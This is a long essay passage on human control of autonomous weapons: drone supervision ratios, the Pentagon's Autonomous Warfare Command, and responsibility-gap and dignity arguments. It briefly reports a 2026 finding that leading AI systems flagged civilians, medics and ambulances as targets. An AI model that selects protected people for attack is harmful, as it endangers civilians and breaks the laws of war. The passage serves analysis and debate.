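Large numbers of drones can overwhelm human supervisors even when the drones don't coordinate. Ukraine bought or built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. For 2026 it allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million, according to Kryzhanivska. Many are for reconnaissance, and few belong to a swarm in the strict sense, a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions. Even the group over Zaporizhzhia was apparently not coordinating by radio.

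Researchers at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out in the early 2000s to estimate how many robots one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can search for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of help, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. After helping the first drone, the operator has a minute to help the other four.

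By contrast, under the existing staffing formula that Boulanin and colleagues cite, five drones with one payload each would need eleven people.

Fan-out is a reasonable way to plan for robots that inspect pipelines, but it works badly when each interaction is a decision to kill someone. At a fan-out of five, the operator is busy every second, with no time allowed for regaining context after switching between drones or for two drones needing attention at once. The formula also ignores the quality of the decision, so cutting each review from 15 seconds to 5 raises the fan-out from 5 to 13 even if the decisions get worse. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.2, and one person can supervise only one drone.

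Requests for review are also likely to come at once, because drones that leave together tend to arrive together. Suppose twenty drones each find a possible target within the same two minutes, and a review takes 30 seconds. One operator can review four in that time. The other sixteen drones follow a setting that somebody chose beforehand. Some targets escape if the drones hold fire without approval, but if they attack unless somebody objects, sixteen strikes go ahead without review or any real supervision by the operator.

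The total work of reviewing targets is easier to staff than the peaks. If all 9 million of Ukraine's drones were single-use weapons launched evenly over a year, a five-minute review of every target would take about 2,050 hours a day. Around 260 people could do that in eight-hour shifts. Flying the drones by hand takes far more labour. Large numbers therefore do less to justify removing human approval than armies sometimes suggest, provided the link works and commanders can stagger the attacks.

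Hepworth and colleagues prefer command to control partly because the number of robots per person is rising. Command may be unavoidable for navigation and formation flying, but that does not mean the person should also stop approving targets.

### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around large numbers of cheap drones. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, described as a way to combine and improve military drone operations. Each armed service will set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous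 Warfare Command*).

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but if it does not pass legislation, the memo's signatories expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers as necessary.

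The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. Neither goal requires software to select targets. But if the command succeeds, it will have many more drones than pilots. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment without limiting how many weapons one person may supervise, so the command's staffing tables may matter more for human control than the directive does.

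### Could autonomous weapons be more humane?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomy could save civilians as well as help win battles. He reasons that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of a target, where a frightened soldier would shoot. Nor would it seek revenge for a dead friend. Arkin points to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended strike against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

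Arkin rightly compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He does not claim that the machines are ready, and has supported a moratorium until they are.

The United States made a broader version of this argument to the CCW in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits. The paper lists munitions that disarm themselves if they fail to explode, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of a strike's effects, more accurate engagement, and machines that reduce the need to shoot immediately in self-defence. Most of these benefits are real, but hardly any depend on a weapon selecting its own target. For example, a person can choose the target of a bomb that disarms itself.

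Much the same is true of Arkin's point about self-preservation. A drone pilot several kilometres away isn't under threat from the person on the screen either, so the pilot can wait before firing. Distance removes the fear, and autonomy adds to this benefit only when the pilot cannot stay in contact with the drone.

The hit rates from Ukraine may be the best evidence that automation can reduce harm. At a 15% hit rate, an army fails between five and six times for every hit, and each failure can leave an explosive somewhere nobody intended. At 75%, it fails once for every three hits. But a pilot chooses the target in the system with the 75% rate, so the figures support automatic steering but don't show whether automatic target selection would reduce harm.

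Evidence on target selection is less encouraging. In November 2026 the American company Vals AI reported that leading AI systems had flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets for attack, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). One comparison gave 14 systems the same artificial image twice, described once as a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and once as an image from a computer game. Results from an artificial image may not hold on a battlefield, and purpose-built software might do better. Still, the findings undercut any assumption that a capable general system will apply the laws of war because they were in its training data.

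Arkin could still be right. Settling the question would require records of how often soldiers and machines attack the wrong people under similar conditions, and public data do not allow that comparison. Even a favourable result would hold only for the rules that a particular army had put into its machines. For example, the drone in Zaporizhzhia could not act out of anger, but it was reportedly instructed to look for propane tanks.

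### What control remains under each pressure?

Human control depends in large part on what a weapon does when its operator doesn't respond. An army can require the pilot to lock on to a target before jamming cuts the link, and make the drone return or disarm itself if the pilot hasn't done so. A person then still chooses the target, but some missions fail. Armies already accept such failures with ordinary drones, most of which miss. For fixed targets, planners can choose the exact object before launch, so the weapon needs no link.

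Missile defences need to fire by default unless a person stops them, because a gun that waits for approval will usually fire too late. People can still decide when the gun is in automatic mode, which directions are off limits and whether it may engage anything with a crew. They can also stop it after an engagement to check what it hit, if no second missile is on the way.

Humans can still approve each strike when there are many drones, if the drones hold fire until they receive approval. Commanders can stagger launches and put more reviewers on duty for an attack than for a quiet night. An army that wants every drone to strike at the same moment has to choose each target beforehand or find a reviewer for each drone.

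Human control is hardest to keep when jamming, speed and large numbers combine. If an army sends dozens of drones far behind enemy lines, under heavy jamming, to hunt moving vehicles, pilots can't lock on in time and planners can't name the targets in advance. People can then control only where and how long the drones search, which protects civilians only in areas where there are few. Near a town, the army has to either call off the attack or let the drones choose the targets.

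## Who is responsible when a supervised weapon kills the wrong people?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be blamed. Some philosophers expect autonomous weapons to cause such harms routinely, and think this alone is a reason not to use them. Supervision doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the person supervising a weapon may have no real chance to stop it.

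### How the argument works

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that whoever controls a machine is to blame for the harm it does. The manufacturer hands control to the user through instructions that explain what the machine will do. The owner of a candle is therefore to blame if it burns down a house during normal use, while the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

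A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it drives over and records how hard each kind was to cross. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. More careful programming would not have prevented every error, because learning by trial and error makes some unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

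Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. An aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why.
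2. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people. It is also unfair if the weapon has learned to make choices they could not predict, just as parents don't answer for what their grown children do.
3. Blaming the commander is unfair if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the order to deploy it did not determine whom it attacked.
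4. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless people can punish it, and punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but the victims' families would hardly feel that anyone had paid for the crime.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

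Sparrow accepts that human approval of each strike avoids the problem for a while, but the problem returns when the person relies on the machine's analysis. His example is a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for trusting it. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position.

### Can a commander answer for a risk?

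The third step is the weakest. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its commander remains responsible, as with artillery shells that may land off target. The argument works only if the machine acts on ends of its own. No weapon described so far does that, not even the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition of control came up in the discussion of the radar hunt, distinguishes control over a particular strike from control over the risk of one. The crew did not control whether the munition hit the truck beside the school, but it did control whether there was any risk of a strike, because the munition could not have hit anything without a launch. People who risk others' lives owe an explanation even if they hoped for a different result. For example, if the leader of a mountain rescue sends rangers after an injured climber and one of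 them dies, the leader has to justify the decision but may not deserve blame.

Making the commander answerable gives the victims' relatives someone to question, though not necessarily someone to condemn. It also assumes that the commander roughly knew the risk. If a commander accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting civilians but the true chance is one in ten, the commander has not knowingly accepted the higher risk.

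In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, abducted and armed children, and few would say that the children's limited independence excuses Kony. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like giving a learner the car keys and staying at home. The same reasoning applies to a commander who could have known that a machine was not up to the task.

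Others would assign responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would do this through the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This ensures that there is an identified person to hold responsible, and it might make that person more cautious. But Sparrow's objection was about fairness, and agreeing to take the blame for a killing doesn't make someone guilty of it. Such an agreement could be reason enough for a minister to resign, but a criminal court should require more before convicting anyone.

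### Is some unblamed killing tolerable?

Simpson and Müller also reject the first step, that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. If a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability a system ought to have. A weapon might meet its tolerance level and still kill, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants.

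One objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas an army that sends drones protects its own soldiers by endangering foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians can benefit too. Villagers below a new dam face a new danger, but they are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. Likewise, they argue, an attack with autonomous weapons should be compared with an attack by human soldiers, not with peace. They require that the weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

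This works for a single operation, if anyone can measure both risks, but it is less convincing for a whole war. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians per operation and drones would kill six. If the drones are so cheap that the army carries out ten operations instead of five, 60 civilians die instead of 50.

It is also impossible to judge from one strike whether a weapon is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in a thousand. One hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug exceeds that limit. An army could likewise call a disastrous strike one of the few errors expected from a good weapon, and outsiders could not check this without records of all the weapon's other strikes.

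### When is a wrong strike a crime?

Moral blame and criminal guilt are different. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) explains that war crimes generally require someone to have acted "willfully", meaning intentionally or recklessly. People act recklessly when they know that harm may follow and accept that possibility. Ordinary negligence, which is failing to guard against a risk one should have noticed, is usually not enough for a war crime.

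The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Read literally, this standard is harder to prove than recklessness.

A programmer who designs a weapon to kill civilians is clearly a criminal, and so is a commander who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a commander who studies the test results, chooses a suitable area and turns out to be wrong has probably committed no crime. The law treats a soldier's honest mistake the same way.

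Autonomous weapons make it possible for what looks like an atrocity to happen without anyone having a guilty mind. If soldiers kill everyone in a village, some of them almost certainly meant to. Crootof imagines a robot on guard duty that kills everyone in a village, although nobody intended it or knowingly accepted the risk.

**Command responsibility** makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Crootof finds that the doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so there is no underlying crime, and a commander cannot punish a machine. "Reason to know" also requires that the commander had some alarming information. Human Rights Watch (2015), which considers existing law inadequate for these weapons, asks whether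 one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model.

Spadaro makes a more basic objection in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*: the doctrine presupposes a relationship between two people, and controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. That seems right. The ordinary rules on intent and recklessness apply to the commander as the weapon's user.

Lawmakers could make negligence a war crime. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. Crootof is wary of this approach because criminal law is supposed to forbid conduct outright, whereas negligence involves weighing the cost of precautions against the harm they would prevent. An army could instead discipline a careless commander, for example by removing them, without calling them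 a war criminal. The ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions' protocols says that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

Better records would help with proof. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that software can record what information people considered and which options they rejected. Such a log could show that a commander ignored a warning, or that there was no warning.

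### Should the state pay even if nobody was at fault?

A state is responsible for its forces' violations of the law of war, whatever any individual knew. It must make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or apologising. In practice, states resist admitting fault. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but never admitted fault.

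Crootof proposes a separate category of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and tort law grew partly in response to the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution. A state would be strictly liable for serious violations by its autonomous weapons, and would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Victims would not need to find out which programmer or officer made the mistake. The state chooses and deploys the weapons, so it is in the best position to make them safer, and it can afford to pay.

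States might also accept liability more readily if it did not involve an accusation of crime. Many already compensate victims voluntarily. The United States, for example, paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

A rich army could come to treat compensation for dead civilians as an operating cost. Crootof keeps criminal law for intentional and reckless attacks, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Compensation also doesn't give victims what Human Rights Watch calls the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, though no fair system can offer that when nobody is guilty.

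A careful attack can also kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law, and a scheme limited to violations would then pay nothing. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) observes that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians it affects.

### Too much blame for one person, too little for the rest

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

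"Pilot error" is a poor description of what happened on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Crootof cites Elish's account, in which the aircraft stalled so severely that the readings were outside the alarm's range and the alarm fell silent. Whenever the pilot did the right thing, the stall eased enough to set the alarm off again, so he seemed to be making matters worse.

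Someone who supervises a weapon can be blamed in the same way, since the log may list only one name beside the decision to strike. But armed forces do not always blame the operator, as the Patriot case showed, and nobody aboard the Vincennes was publicly punished. Excusing the crew can also shield the system from scrutiny if the inquiry ends there.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" for harms to which many people contribute, but for which no one seems to have done or known enough to be answerable. Armies have this problem even with ordinary bombs, and software makes it worse. Crootof quotes an observation that teams write programs with millions of lines of code and no member knows the whole program. Investigators who can't divide the blame among dozens of people may be tempted to put it all on the operator.

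### One strike, four people

Suppose an army is hunting truck-mounted rocket launchers in farmland. Its drones attack whatever they identify as a launcher unless a supervisor stops them within 15 seconds. A drone selects a flatbed truck carrying irrigation pipes. The supervisor, who is watching six drones, sees a blurred heat image of long tubes on a truck and lets the attack proceed, killing five farm workers.

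The designer had noticed that the software sometimes mistook pipes for launch tubes, and had entered this in a list of known faults. The tester had run the drone past 300 civilian trucks in a desert, none of them carrying pipes, without a false match, and had approved it for "open terrain". The commander read the approval but never received the list of faults, and assumed that farmland counted as open terrain.

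For blame to be fair, each of them would need to have known certain things, or to have been at fault for not knowing them, and to have been able to act on them:

| Person | Needed to know | Needed to be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | That the army would use the drone near farms | Correct the fault or get a warning to commanders |
| Tester | That the trials left out loads common on farms | Extend the trials or restrict the approval |
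| Commander | That the drone confused pipes with launch tubes, or was untested around farms | Use another weapon, or require approval for each strike |
| Operator | That the truck might well be civilian | Examine the image and stop the attack in time |

The operator has the strongest excuse. The image showed the same misleading shape that had caused the software's error, and the operator could not seek other evidence in 15 seconds.

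The tester probably has the weakest excuse. Even for trucks like those in the desert, 300 passes without an error are only moderate evidence of reliability. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 passes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials provided no evidence about trucks carrying pipes. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, endorses asking whether it is "reasonably predictable" that a learning weapon will comply with the law. Nobody can answer that without knowing where the army will use the weapon, so a competent tester would have asked.

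The commander should perhaps have asked what "open terrain" meant. The designer reported the fault and may have had no power to do more. The designer knew about the pipes and the commander knew about the farms, but nobody knew about both, so the tracing condition arguably fails. On these facts, two people may have been negligent, but nobody was reckless, and a war crimes prosecution would probably fail. Under Crootof's original scheme, the state would pay if the strike counted as a serious violation.

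Small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If the operator had seen workers sitting on the pipes and had time to press the button, letting the attack proceed would be hard to excuse. A commander who had read the list of faults and still launched the drones among farm traffic might well have been reckless.

The same applies to a commander who hears about the five deaths and sends the drones back the next day without changing anything. But if the army doesn't pass on reports of such strikes, every commander in the region can make the same honest mistake once.

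## Does a human decision respect the dignity of the people attacked?

Suppose an enemy soldier is carrying ammunition to the front alone at night. An autonomous drone detects a walking figure with a heavy load, in an area that its commander has confirmed is free of civilians, and kills the soldier. The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers. The drone made no mistake, no bystander died, and the commander accepts responsibility. Many people would still object to a machine killing a human being, and they often say that it violates the soldier's dignity.

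Dignity here means a worth that every person has and that others must respect even when they are entitled to harm that person. Prisoners of war keep it, and so in a sense do the dead, whose bodies soldiers may not mutilate. Critics of autonomous weapons have based several arguments on this idea or similar ones. The arguments differ in what a human would have to contribute to make the killing acceptable, so human oversight might satisfy one but not another.

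### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the UN and in 2013 called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, distinguishes whether machines can hit the right targets from whether they should have power over life and death even if they can. The argument that they should not goes roughly as follows:

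1. People whom the law of war allows an enemy to kill keep their other rights, including the right to dignity.
2. Dignity requires others to treat each person as a separate and irreplaceable individual, and not as an object.
3. A fully autonomous weapon acts on a decision that people made in advance and in the abstract, and nobody considers the person it kills.
4. Using such a weapon therefore reduces that person to an object to be destroyed.

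Heyns supports the third premise with two comparisons. Many lawyers consider a mandatory death penalty a violation of the right to life, because no judge can consider whether the particular prisoner should die. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board. In both cases lawmakers had decided beforehand that a category of people could be killed.

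But the passengers were innocent and the prisoner was already in custody. Heyns acknowledges that war is different because commanders may target people for belonging to the enemy's forces. A rifleman who shoots the ammunition carrier does not have to consider anything else about the person.

A better reason for wanting a human to make the decision is that a human can show mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns describes a person's judgement as a second threshold. Even when an attack is legal, somebody must still think it necessary and warranted, and autonomous weapons remove this step. Few people under attack have a real chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity, but people attacked by a machine cannot even hope to. Heyns adds that people on the attacking side lose something too, the chance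 to make a moral choice about a killing done in their name.

If mercy matters, someone must be able to see the soldier and hold fire. Yet Heyns requires only that people deliberate somewhere in the process leading to an attack, not necessarily before every shot, and says the dignity problem "does not arise" where they have meaningful control. Heyns thinks it could be acceptable, for example, to use a weapon that enters a building to kill a commander whom a person has identified, sparing the civilians whom a bomb would kill. But the weapon would kill the commander even if he begged for his life, so it offers no more hope of mercy than the drone does.

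### A decision nobody may delegate

Peter Asaro is stricter about when the human decision must occur. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues as follows:

1. A killing is legitimate only if someone has made an informed and considered judgement about it in the particular case.
2. An automated process cannot make such a judgement, however accurate its results are.
3. People may hand over their authority to kill only to someone who can make that judgement and answer for it.
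4. They must therefore not hand it over to a machine.

According to Asaro, the law of war needs interpretation, unlike the rules of chess. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. An attacker applying these tests to someone digging beside a road at night has to judge the digger's intentions and the likely effects of the digging.

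This shows that the decision is hard for a machine, but not that a machine should never make it. Asaro argues that it never should by comparing the decision to a court's. Due process includes the right to question a rule, and its application to one's own case, in front of someone who can understand the objection, so Asaro would reject a computer as a judge however accurate it was. But the comparison fits war badly, because a defendant can argue with a human judge, whereas the ammunition carrier could not argue with either a sniper or a drone.

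MacIntosh (2017) also doubts that delegation to machines raises a new problem, because commanders already rely on soldiers they do not directly control. On this view, what matters is whether a robot is good enough for the task. Asaro would reply that a soldier, unlike a robot, can bear responsibility. This difference is real, but it concerns responsibility more than the dignity of the person who dies.

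Asaro argues that the person making the decision needs training, relevant information and enough time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the decision. He writes that someone who has to approve a stream of targets quickly may be "no better than an automaton".

### Killing as a relation between people

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1972 that even hostile acts in war must remain a relation between people. The attacker should direct the act at the other person "as a subject", who could recognise it as a response to something about them. Shooting at a gunner to stop the gunner shooting can meet this condition, but killing the gunner's family for the same purpose cannot.

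Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that respecting an enemy's humanity requires a relation between the killer and the person killed. When an autonomous weapon selects its victim, this relation is missing because no human decides whether that individual should live or die. In Sparrow's view, the attack is therefore disrespectful even if the target is lawful.

Sparrow then identifies the weakness in this argument: it treats the machine as the killer. If the machine is only a tool, the relation is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. That officer doesn't know who they will be, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away rarely knows either. When a soldier lays a mine, its victim hasn't even been determined yet.

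Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. Societies differ about what counts as mutilating a corpse, for example, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any of these customs. A survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow takes to mean that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person "like vermin". On this view, the officer does have a relation with the ammunition carrier, but it is contemptuous. This is so even if a crewed helicopter could have fired the same missile, because the officer chose to send a robot.

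A wrong that depends on convention could disappear if the convention changed. People might get used to killer robots, as they have got used to guided missiles. The survey is also weaker evidence than Sparrow needs, because respondents who dislike these weapons may fear malfunctions more than disrespect. A widely shared attitude is also a fairly weak reason for choosing one weapon if another would save lives.

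### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) makes two objections meant to hold however good the technology becomes. The first, as set out in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, and a machine can only follow such a list, so a machine cannot exercise moral judgement. The post answers that a machine might learn from many examples without anyone writing the rules down. That has since become the usual way to build AI systems, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2015.

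Their second objection applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it lacks the attitudes that this involves.
3. There is therefore something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have killed.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. An army may be unable to screen out every sociopath, but a policy of recruiting large numbers of them would be disturbing. They think deploying autonomous weapons would be similarly disturbing.

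Such recruits are disturbing partly because they seem likely to commit crimes sooner or later. If the example rules that out, the objection is somewhat weaker. And if the weapon is a tool, the motive that matters is the commander's, which may be good.

Oddly, the argument also counts against a smarter mine that spared civilians but not against an ordinary one, because only the smarter mine would choose its victims, and it would do so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this, but they treat the objection as one strong consideration among others. The smarter mine could therefore still be better overall, and autonomous weapons could be acceptable if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

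### What can oversight supply?

Any of four people might be behind the ammunition carrier's death:

| Who decides | Considers this soldier? | Can spare this soldier? | Acts on what reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman who watches and deliberates | Yes | Yes | Their own, good or bad |
| Operator who approves a list in seconds | Hardly | In principle | Mainly the software's recommendation |
| Artillery crew shelling a track | No | No | An order, and the reasons behind it |
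| Commander who limits a drone's area and time | No | Only by calling off the search | The plan for the operation |

Only the rifleman can meet the requirements of all four arguments, but may still fail to do so. A human decision therefore makes respect possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The operator's list may include the ammunition carrier's name, which the artillery crew will never know, but the operator can read the name without considering the person. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people who act on a decision-support system's output maintain respect for those affected. This is plausible if the operator weighs the recommendation, but less so if the operator approves it in seconds, because hurried people can readily defer to software.

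Mercy also requires that a reviewer be free to reject correct recommendations, not only wrong ones. An operator under orders to approve every lawful target cannot spare a person carrying ammunition, however long the review lasts.

The artillery crew is a harder case for the dignity arguments. The crew shells a track that enemy soldiers use at night, without seeing anyone. Nobody considers the soldier carrying ammunition as an individual or has a chance to show mercy, yet most people accept artillery as a legitimate weapon. A commander who confines an autonomous drone to the same track for twenty minutes is in much the same position. Anyone who objects only to the drone has to explain how the two cases differ.

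One possible difference is how the victim becomes a target. Someone chose where the shells land, whereas sensor processing determines whom the drone kills. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) objects to targeting people this way. Human Rights Watch argues that the algorithms reduce people to data points. A target profile for a person might consist of body heat, an upright shape and a long object in the hands. A sentry with a rifle matches that profile, but a farmer with a hoe may match it too. Human Rights Watch also warns that biased programming or training data could lead a weapon to discriminate, for example by race or disability.

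A rifleman's night sight also shows only a warm shape, so turning people into data cannot be the whole problem. But the rifleman can keep looking and may notice something no designer thought of, such as that the figure is limping or carrying a child. The drone's profile contains only what its designers put into it or trained the drone to detect. This makes profile-based killing worse than a careful rifleman's decision, but it is harder to show that such killing is worse than shelling, where nobody looks at the victim.

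### Is dignity too vague to settle the question?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sees strong reasons for a ban but advises campaigners not to rest it on dignity alone. She accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the word has several meanings. She lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who have criticised relying on dignity in this debate.

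Whether human control can protect dignity depends on what "dignity" means. Sharkey describes the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen's argument that autonomous weapons are undignified partly because their users face no physical danger while their targets do. Ulgen also objects that some missiles burn their victims' bodies and that living under constant threat harms civilians psychologically. These objections apply equally to a drone with a human pilot, so requiring human approval would not resolve them. Approval helps only if dignity requires that whoever decides to kill understands what it means to die. People who demand human control to protect dignity therefore need to say what they mean by the word.

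A concept can have clear cases even if its boundaries are vague. The German court applied the concept of dignity to the hijacked airliner, and hardly anyone needs a definition of it to see that mutilating a corpse is wrong. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* recommends a different strategy from Sharkey's. Putting dignity first is attractive because better sensors could defeat an argument about accuracy but not one about dignity. The risk is that people who do not share the intuition about dignity have no reason to support the ban.

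Critics also point out that human soldiers kill people in undignified ways. Sparrow concedes that the ethics of war permits weapons that leave soldiers burnt, or bleeding to death in the mud. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow had partly anticipated this objection when he noted that the comparison might make people less comfortable with mines and anonymous long-range killing instead of more comfortable with robots. That is a fair answer for anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned, but few people would extend it to all artillery.

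Another reply concerns how armies change over time. Heyns thinks that people sometimes learn from the horror of war and pass the lesson on to their children, and he sees little reason to expect machines to look for ways of avoiding violence. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who administer it as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine erode moral restraint. This claim could be tested, but there is hardly any evidence yet on autonomous weapons. If it is true, it also counts against having people in an office approve names from a list all day, because that work is also authorised and routine.

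### Would fewer wrongful deaths show more respect?

Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier who understands morality but selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that understands nothing but does so only 5% of the time. If each attack kills one person, the soldier would wrongly kill 20 people in 100 attacks and the machine 5, so insisting on the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful deaths. The reply to Sparrow similarly concludes that if an army may send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, using the weapons is compatible with respect.

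Heyns replies that human rights law also forbids torture, even if torturing someone would save lives. But a ban on torture protects the person who would otherwise be tortured, while a ban on autonomous weapons may give the ammunition carrier only a small chance of mercy, since a rifleman can lawfully fire instead. In the example, the ban harms 15 people whom nobody was entitled to kill.

Sparrow objects to judging machines by comparison with human soldiers. He argues that soldiers who carelessly kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by saying that others kill three. For him, the right standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection, even if soldiers seldom meet it. Heyns considers perfection too much to ask of a machine, since people also make mistakes, but would scrutinise machines more closely than the average soldier. *In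 defense of virtuous autonomous systems* requires only that a machine perform better than the average soldier. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which standard machines should meet, and better test results would not resolve that part.

Civilians might have their own view of which attacks respect their dignity. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's ground operations, which were more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker offers people a choice between two threats. Sparrow is right about consent, and a preference for drones does not justify attacking at all. But the preference may still be good evidence of which attack the people at risk would consider less disrespectful.

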